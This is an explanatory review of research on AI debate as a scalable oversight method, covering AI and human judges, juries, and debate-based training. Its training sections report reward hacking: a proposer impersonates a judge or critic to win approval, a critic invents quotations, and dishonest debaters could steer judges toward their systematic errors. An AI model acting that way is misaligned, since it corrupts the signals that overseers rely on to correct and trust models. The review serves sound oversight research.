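The table compares full debate with open consultancy. The numbers in some model names are parameter counts in billions, and the last column is the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted an incorrect solution.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 16.0% to 8.7% |
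| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 18.3% to 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 27.7% to 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 13.5% to 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 13.3% to 14.9% |

The two logic results come from about 120 puzzles each and are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 points for Opus.

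Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting incorrect solutions, and the judge rejected hardly any additional correct ones. If the verdict is used as a training reward, this is more useful than getting the judge to accept more correct solutions, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while withholding reward from a right one only slows learning. After the debates, Opus 4.5 still accepted 22 of 47 incorrect solutions, and nearly a quarter of the solutions it approved were wrong.

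In one code problem, the program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected an input only if s was smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs, found that the program handled them correctly and accepted it. When there was a critic, it argued that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge then made its own test, with n = 3 and s = 3, and saw the program return a tree whose sum was 5.

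Adding an extra model is not enough by itself to help the judge. On the code task, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend their own solution. This didn't significantly help the larger Qwen judge, and it lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

#### No measurable benefit from rebuttals

In the three pairings that gained, judges did as well with only the critic's first statement as with the whole debate, and they reached the same verdict both ways in 94% to 99% of cases. The short version used about half as much text and, for Opus, cost an estimated $0.76 per puzzle instead of $1.55.

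Kenton and colleagues had found a similar result when they compared one round with three. The result fits poorly with the PSPACE theorem, in which the range of problems a judge can decide depends on many alternating turns. Perhaps the solutions in this experiment were short enough that one objection was sufficient. The models also had no training in debate, which could change how critics use the later rounds. For now, the evidence from unassisted models without this training supports a single critique more than a long debate.

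### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". For this, the critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that difference can't explain why only three gained.

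The next table covers both parts of the condition. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the solution, calculated from the published error rates. The other columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict.

| Judge | Critic's lead | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19 points | 99% | 98% |
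| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 12 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −6 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 point | 67% | 53% |

The last two judges checked less once a critic had spoken. With only the critic's first statement, their rates fell to 16% and 25%.

In one debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic found a real bug, but the judge still accepted the program. The proposer's program printed 4 for the input n = 0, where the correct answer is 1. The critic said that this input would fail, although it got the program's output wrong. The judge then wrote out a table of tests in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case. The program contains no such case, but the judge declared it correct with 99% confidence.

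#### How well the condition holds up

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are very few. They also derived the condition from the same data it is meant to explain. Both parts of the condition hold in three pairings and both fail in two, so the experiment can't show whether either part would be enough alone. Testing an excellent critic with a careless judge would be informative, but the experiment didn't include such a pairing.

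The evidence on checking is weaker because Claude Opus read the transcripts and decided whether each judge had done its own checking, and nobody has compared its decisions with a human reader's. A drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be explained by Opus's mistakes, but small differences between judges are unreliable.

The evidence for the first part is better because Elasky and colleagues also changed the judge while keeping the debates the same. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model that had played proposer and critic. They also tried a simpler prompt, because the original told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests, which sometimes led the judge to invent faults in correct programs.

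| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate scores barely moved, while consultancy scores rose as the judge got better at assessing solutions alone. The condition predicts this, because a judge as good as the critic has little to learn from it. The table also shows that about half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the baseline worse, so 7.3 points is the more reliable estimate. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because that judge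 produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

The first part of the condition is also less surprising than it may sound, because on the three pairings that gained, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1. Its gain over judging the solution alone was therefore roughly the lead the critic already had over it. A developer could have used the critic's verdict directly as the reward and obtained nearly the same labels.

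The judge is needed if the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't test dishonest critics. The instructions described the debate as a collaborative review, in which the critic would lose by objecting to a solution that the judge found correct. A critic with aims of its own might approve bad solutions or invent faults in good ones. Even the cooperative critics did this by mistake. On the code task, they rejected a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of their verdicts, often after tracing the code incorrectly. On the logic puzzles the share was below 2%, probably because a made-up rule is easy to check against the example grids. A judge who can't run a program is more likely to believe a false account of what it does.

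The proposer and critic were also the same model, and copies of one model tend to share mistakes. As critic, Opus 4.6 endorsed 24 of its own 47 incorrect solutions. A critic from another company might catch more of them, but the study never paired two different models.

### The need for known answers

Code and logic puzzles are convenient because a computer can check the answers, but the check itself can be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako had found that debate made judges much worse. Judges accepted 90% of incorrect programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The 2026 paper attributes this to faults in the collection. One task, for example, asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day, which makes ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but its test expects nine. Both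 debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and this counted as a mistake by the judge.

After reviewing all 1,140 tasks, Elasky and colleagues changed the description or tests of 768 and excluded four. The faults they list make the original result unreliable. But their main experiments don't include the repaired tasks, so it is unclear how much of the bad result would disappear with them.

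They also avoided mathematics problems that are marked only by their final answer. In a pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number through a step it hadn't justified, and the critic didn't object. Judged by the final answer alone, the critic would have succeeded, even though it should have challenged that step.

Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can help with tasks such as assessing research proposals, where an objection might expose a hidden assumption that a judge can then examine. They recommend that developers first measure, on a small sample, whether the critic performs better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Comparing the critic's performance with the judge's again requires known answers, which are missing for work beyond human judgement.

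## Human judges, prior beliefs and juries

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were AI models, but in Irving and colleagues' original proposal the judge is a person. A person who already believes the wrong answer may side with the debater who agrees with her. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases among the reasons human judgments could put systematic errors into a training signal.

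### Debates about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion before and after a debate. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific claims, with one true and one false claim in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Every debate had two versions, one for each order of the arguments, so the 100 pairs produced 200 debates.

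The participants were members of the public who had agreed not to look anything up. Each of them judged only one topic:

1. The participant chose between two general statements. For one topic, these were that humans have developed supersonic aircraft and that they haven't managed to. Carro and colleagues call people who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous".
2. The participant chose between two specific claims and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it funded exploratory research and dropped the idea as not viable.
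3. The participant read the debate about these claims.
4. The participant chose between the claims again.

Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist is unlikely to believe there was a market for them, so a person's general belief should make one of the specific claims more attractive. In practice, people's general and specific answers matched about 67% of the time. A debate can correct only judges who start out wrong and mislead only those who start out right. A lopsided sample would hide one of these effects, so if one group was much larger than the other, Carro and colleagues removed some of its members at random.

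In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Unlike debaters in the experiments with hidden stories, neither could prove its point with a certified quote, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which of two confident accounts was more plausible.

### How people's answers changed

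Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with people and report 507 participants, but the percentages they published correspond to 493, divided as follows.

| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.25%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) |
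| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) |

The main result is the statistically significant rise from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). But 57.6% is only 7.6 points better than a coin toss. If 92 people guessed at random, 53 or more of them would be right about 9% of the time. This experiment therefore shows that debate improved people's answers, but not that the improved answers were better than guesses.

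The group also had an unlucky start, since the other four groups began at 50% to 52%, so some improvement would be likely even if people simply guessed again. But they didn't switch at random, since 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong claim switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right claim switched away from it.

The two groups that went on to a discussion are a useful check, because they had read the same kind of debate and answered again before talking to anyone. Of the 324 people in these two groups and the main group, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. This is clearly better than chance, but about 10 points is a more realistic estimate of the gain than 16.

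Debate helped most where the prior belief was wrong. In the main group, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges with erroneous beliefs and from 62% to 70% among those with grounded ones. The judges with erroneous beliefs had more room to improve, and neither change is statistically significant on its own.

In the consultancy experiment, people questioned a single copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which defended the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others. Sixteen people switched to the right claim and 18 switched away from it. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than after a debate (58 to 68). The consultant evidently persuaded people without making them better informed. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

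Judges' confidence was more informative after debates. In the main group and the group that talked with other people, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85. Developers could keep only the confident verdicts as training data, but here that would have meant discarding almost three quarters of all verdicts. It would also reward debaters for making judges feel sure, which the consultants did even when they were wrong.

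#### Whether the benefit carries over to related questions

One group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate about the flight ban, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. In this group 58.4% chose the right claim, close to the 57.6% in the main group, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate transfers to related claims.

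The data are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. The 58.4% has a p-value of 1.0 when compared with chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%. The difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so results that are "almost the same" are compatible with both complete transfer and hardly any.

The p-value of 1.0 also does not prove that there was no transfer. Carro and colleagues corrected for the large number of tests they ran, which raises every p-value, up to a maximum of 1. The uncorrected probability that 89 people would do this well by guessing is about 7%. However, the debaters were told to base all their arguments on the general statement, which may have made transfer easier than it would be after an ordinary debate.

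### Beliefs that people hold strongly

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* because many people have firm opinions about it. They screened 650 people and picked 34 with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. These 68 judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. In debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false, both citing reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy defended a side chosen at random. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each method.

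| Judges | Debate: right before and after | Consultancy: right before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for sceptics. Their text says the 4.7-point advantage is not statistically significant, but a figure caption gives it a p-value below 0.01. The number of sessions supports the text. However, debate helped both groups equally, by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better.

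Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant too much. When they had the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they gave up their answer in about 60% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. Across all sessions, mainstream judges went from right to wrong 22.9% of the time with a consultant and 8.6% with a debate. However, a test of whether debate's advantage differs between mainstream and sceptical judges was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

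Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

Each person judged several claims with each method, so the 448 sessions are not independent and the simpler p-values overstate the certainty of the results. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant one debate. The two studies have different weaknesses, topics and debaters, yet both found that debate made people moderately more accurate and that a consultant with a randomly assigned side did not. Strong prior beliefs didn't prevent the improvement.

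### AI models with prior beliefs

Carro and colleagues also ran over 40 experiments with AI judges and collected more than 75,000 verdicts. The following results are for judges given no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
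| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The only significant changes were GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, and it did at least as badly with a consultant, falling from 84.38% to 76.56%.

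The contrast with people in the title of Carro and colleagues' paper needs careful reading, because the models began far ahead of the human judges and so had less to gain. They probably knew most of these facts from their training. All of them except Gemma also finished at least as accurate as the people in the main group. A developer who only wanted correct verdicts on these claims would do better to ask GPT-5.2, or even Claude Sonnet 4, than a person who has read a debate. The models would not have this head start on questions that nobody has answered yet.

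To study wrong beliefs, Carro and colleagues wrote in each AI judge's instructions that it believed one of the general statements. When the assigned belief was false, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right claim 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. When the belief was true, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Debate seemed to strengthen the judge's initial belief, the opposite of its effect on human judges who started out wrong. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%.

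Such judges were instructed to stay in character and not to rely on general knowledge, but also to revise their assigned belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that keeps its belief may therefore be playing its role as instructed rather than resisting persuasion.

Rahman and colleagues reached a more favourable result with a similar technique. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges. With these personas, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of debates correctly, compared with 69.8% without them and 70.1% for the human judges. They see this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced models. But the judge was the same model as the debaters, so there was no capability gap. It is also unclear why a persona would improve accuracy, and the judges with assigned beliefs in the 2026 study did no better than people.

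### Systematic errors and the case for a jury

The small models that acted as judges in Carro and colleagues' study tended to favor the argument that came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. This did little harm to the experiment, because each debate appeared in both orders. But a debater who could choose to speak first would win most debates before these judges, whether its claim was true or false.

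Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's systematic errors of this kind. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that these errors could let dishonest debaters win, as Carro and colleagues report. In a recursive protocol, such as the ledger debate, the debaters influence which small claim the judge finally settles. The judge therefore has to be right about any claim that a dishonest debater can steer the debate to, not just about most claims.

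Suppose a judge is right about 95% of the small claims that could come up, and all her mistakes concern very small probabilities. If the final claim were picked at random, she would be wrong 5% of the time. But a dishonest debater who has learned her weakness can try to turn every dispute into one about very small probabilities, and she could then be wrong most of the time. If her verdicts are the training reward, the debater would learn to do this.

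Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. A dishonest debater would then need a claim that most of the jurors get wrong. As with any majority vote, this helps only if the jurors make different mistakes. Some such claims would remain, but there should be fewer of them and they should be harder to find.

Another defence is to stop the debater from choosing which claim is checked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an organiser deciding whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. She picks one of its J requirements at random and checks it. If there is a conflict, she has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, whatever the AI system tells her. This works for claims that break down into a list of simple checks, but if the list is long and contains a single error, she will need many checks to find it.

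Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. Their debaters defended fixed claims and knew nothing about the judges' beliefs, so they couldn't search for a jury's weak spots, which is the threat that worries Voudouris and colleagues. The results only show whether juries are more accurate in ordinary debates, which is a much easier test.

### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues formed human juries from 216 people in the three experiments with debates about the same claims. They sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. They then took a majority vote, with each vote weighted equally, and a weighted vote, with each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence. In the weighted vote, one judge with a confidence of 95 would outvote two with 50 and 40.

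The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. The weighted vote rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any arrangement with human judges. Both increases are significant (p = .028). But after the debate the two voting methods differed by only two groups out of 72, too few to recommend one over the other.

The improvement of 19 points is the difference between votes before and after the debate, so most of it came from the debate rather than the jury. Single judges were right 58.6% of the time after reading a debate, so combining three added perhaps four to seven points, about what one would expect if their mistakes were independent. That is encouraging, given how often AI models make the same mistakes, but 72 groups are too few to measure the gain precisely.

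A jury's verdict also depends on its members' prior beliefs. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86% of groups where the majority held grounded beliefs and 44% of groups where the majority held erroneous ones. To balance a jury, developers would have to know which beliefs matter for a question before anyone knows the answer.

Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person exchanged short messages with two AI models that defended opposite claims, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that was not statistically significant. It seems better to collect people's votes before they talk, as with AI models that discuss a question.

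### Panels of AI judges

The AI panels had three or seven members. Some members received a true general belief and the others a false one, and either side could have a majority of one. In uniform panels, every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels used five models from three companies, and each member also received a random demographic profile.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
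|---|---|---|---|
| 3 uniform, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 7 uniform, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 uniform, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| 7 uniform, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| 3 uniform, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 uniform, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 uniform, discussion until they agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 mixed, discussion | 59.8% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
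| 7 mixed, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

No kind of panel was significantly more accurate after the debate than before it, and seven judges were not reliably better than three. The three-judge majority vote shows why, because when two of the three judges had a false belief, the panel was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues note that Voudouris and colleagues predict this outcome for jurors who share a bias.

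Requiring the judges to agree lowered accuracy the most, by about five points during the discussion (p = .022). In uniform panels of three, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer during an ordinary discussion, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer.

A good jury would persuade mistaken minorities and leave correct ones alone. The next table shows how often each happened.

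| Panel | Minority judges with a true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with a false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges who were right gave way much more often than judges who were wrong, even though they had been slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak, because the difference in three-judge panels is not statistically significant, and judges with a false belief may have followed their instructions more strictly. The judges were also talking among themselves and had no incentive to expose each other's mistakes.

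Mixed panels showed the reverse pattern, and for panels of seven the difference between mixed and uniform panels was statistically significant (p < .001). Mixed panels of seven lost three points of accuracy during the debate, then gained six from discussion (p = .006).

Diversity may explain the better discussions, but the mixed panels were also more accurate before the debate, which suggests that they contained models that kept more of their own knowledge despite the false belief. A single copy of such a model might have done as well as the panel. The demographic profiles could also have had an effect, which the experiment can't separate from the effect of changing the models. Carro and colleagues did not test a mixed panel that votes without discussion, the AI counterpart of the arrangement that worked best for people.

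## Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by using the judge's verdict as their reward. Over many training steps, the debaters adapt to whatever persuades the judge. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments were not trained on verdicts.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones, but accepts 90% of all solutions that end with "I have checked this twice". A model that is right half the time adds this phrase to one solution in a hundred. The phrase would barely affect the judge's accuracy in a single test. But solutions with the phrase get an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for those without it, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every solution includes it, the judge's verdicts no longer depend on whether the solution is right.

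In debate, a critic can tell the judge to ignore the phrase and is rewarded if the judge listens. But the critic is also being trained, and it may find phrases of its own. One-off debates can't show which effect is stronger.

Training by debate also has a different measure of success, which is whether the model's own answers improve. The judge can make many mistakes during training, as long as better answers still receive higher rewards on average.

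### Two forerunners

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns from marked solutions to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that do.
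3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct answers, it became very accurate on grade-school maths problems, but people with 45 seconds per solution found its work increasingly hard to check. The prover-verifier game kept solutions about as easy to check as they were at the start. It also raised accuracy, but by less, and Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax".

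The verifier became harder to fool from round to round when it had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to it.

The game requires the correct answer to every training problem. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters without these answers in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of a model with 8 billion parameters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, which were ranked by the judge's later confidence in that side. The model then learned to prefer the better speech through a version of DPO that also accounts for how much better it was.

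The model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67% after this training, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had not produced a significant gain.

Consultants trained the same way became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters had learned to quote 96% more words from the story, whereas the consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves. A second judge, not used in training, found much the same debaters persuasive as the first did (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that work on one judge.

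Rebuttals showed little sign of helping, since the judge was just as accurate after a single turn, before the debaters had replied to each other. Because the debaters were assigned the answers they defended, the experiment also couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge.

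One training step works as follows:

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
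5. The training algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely. About half of each batch trains the model as proposer and half as critic.

The judge stays frozen, so it never learns from the debates. Averaging eight verdicts makes the reward less noisy than a single yes or no. The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change which strategies are best.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways to train the same model. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge reads the solution without a critique. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with the correct one. The RLVR results show roughly what the model could learn from a perfect judge of final answers. Debate and RLAIF use the correct answers only to measure results, not for training.

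#### How to detect reward hacking

With the correct answers, Kenton and colleagues could sort the judge's verdicts into four groups:

- TP (true positives): correct answers that the judge accepts
- TN (true negatives): incorrect answers that it rejects
- FP (false positives): incorrect answers that it accepts
- FN (false negatives): correct answers that it rejects

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines them into one number:

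MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The measure is 1 for a judge that is always right, about 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The table shows three hypothetical judges assessing 100 answers, of which 70 are correct.

| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably reliable | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
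| Fooled by the proposer | 69 | 1 | 28 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Fooled by the critic | 8 | 62 | 1 | 29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The second judge would look like a success if we measured only reward, even though the answers are the same. MCC falls when either the proposer or the critic fools the judge, and Kenton and colleagues treat a decline in MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

A decline could also occur without hacking. As a proposer improves, it may eliminate its obvious mistakes first, and the judge may then miss the subtle ones that remain. The evidence for hacking is stronger if the reward rises while accuracy falls.

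#### The results

Under ordinary RLAIF, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the proposer's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to drop. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps and did not decline later.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
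| RLAIF | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% |

With RLAIF as the floor and RLVR as the ceiling, the unrounded figures give

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap, but this is a rough estimate because the gap is small. The ceiling comes from a single training run, and if its true value were at the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered about 66%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

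The stability of debate matters more than the two extra points. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could see when RLAIF's accuracy peaked. Developers who train a model on work that nobody can check would see only the reward rising and would probably continue past the peak. PGR doesn't measure this advantage of debate because its floor is RLAIF's peak accuracy.

Slower training may be a simpler explanation for some of the stability. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter, and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. A model that learns more slowly would probably also take longer to learn how to fool the judge. The slower training is also a drawback, since debate takes more steps to reach its peak.

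### What the models learned to do

Under RLAIF, the proposer learned to add commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. During the same training, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the other remaining letters before letter 9 arrives.

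The proposer followed its answer with several paragraphs of commentary, including the remark that Bob, the critic, "can't find flaws", although this training had no critic. The judge accepted the answer but evidently hadn't followed the argument, because it explained that the secretary would type letter 9 last, when the proposer had put it first.

With debate, the proposer stopped producing this kind of commentary, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble about the problem's wording, which rarely did. In one debate, the proposer claimed to have found the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic showed in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution.

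The critic's original instructions were to be impartial and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it hardly ever conceded, because its reward depended only on the proposer losing. A version instructed to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way.

Tricks that fool a judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With RLVR, rewards were much higher on the training problems than on new ones, and the gap widened when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data. When the reward came from the judge instead, the gap was smaller with either amount of data. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while each piece of mathematics helps with only some questions. If so, a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour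 on many others.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. It could hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on the debaters. They also tried a longer debate, in which the proposer rebutted the critique before the judge decided.

The weakened judge remained most reliable with the longer debate, then the ordinary debate, then RLAIF. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training under the weakened judge with a rebuttal reached almost the same accuracy as training under the normal judge without one. In preliminary runs, the rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

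These results help explain why Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals. A judge that can check a critique for itself has less use for the proposer's reply. The weakened judge could not check much, and the critic exploited this by making up quotations and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The rebuttal gave the proposer a chance to object.

The proposer replied to the critic with capital letters, bold type and accusations. But the judge's explanations began to focus on the mathematics again, and the proposer's solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative evidence for longer debates, although neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

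### Models with instructions to mislead

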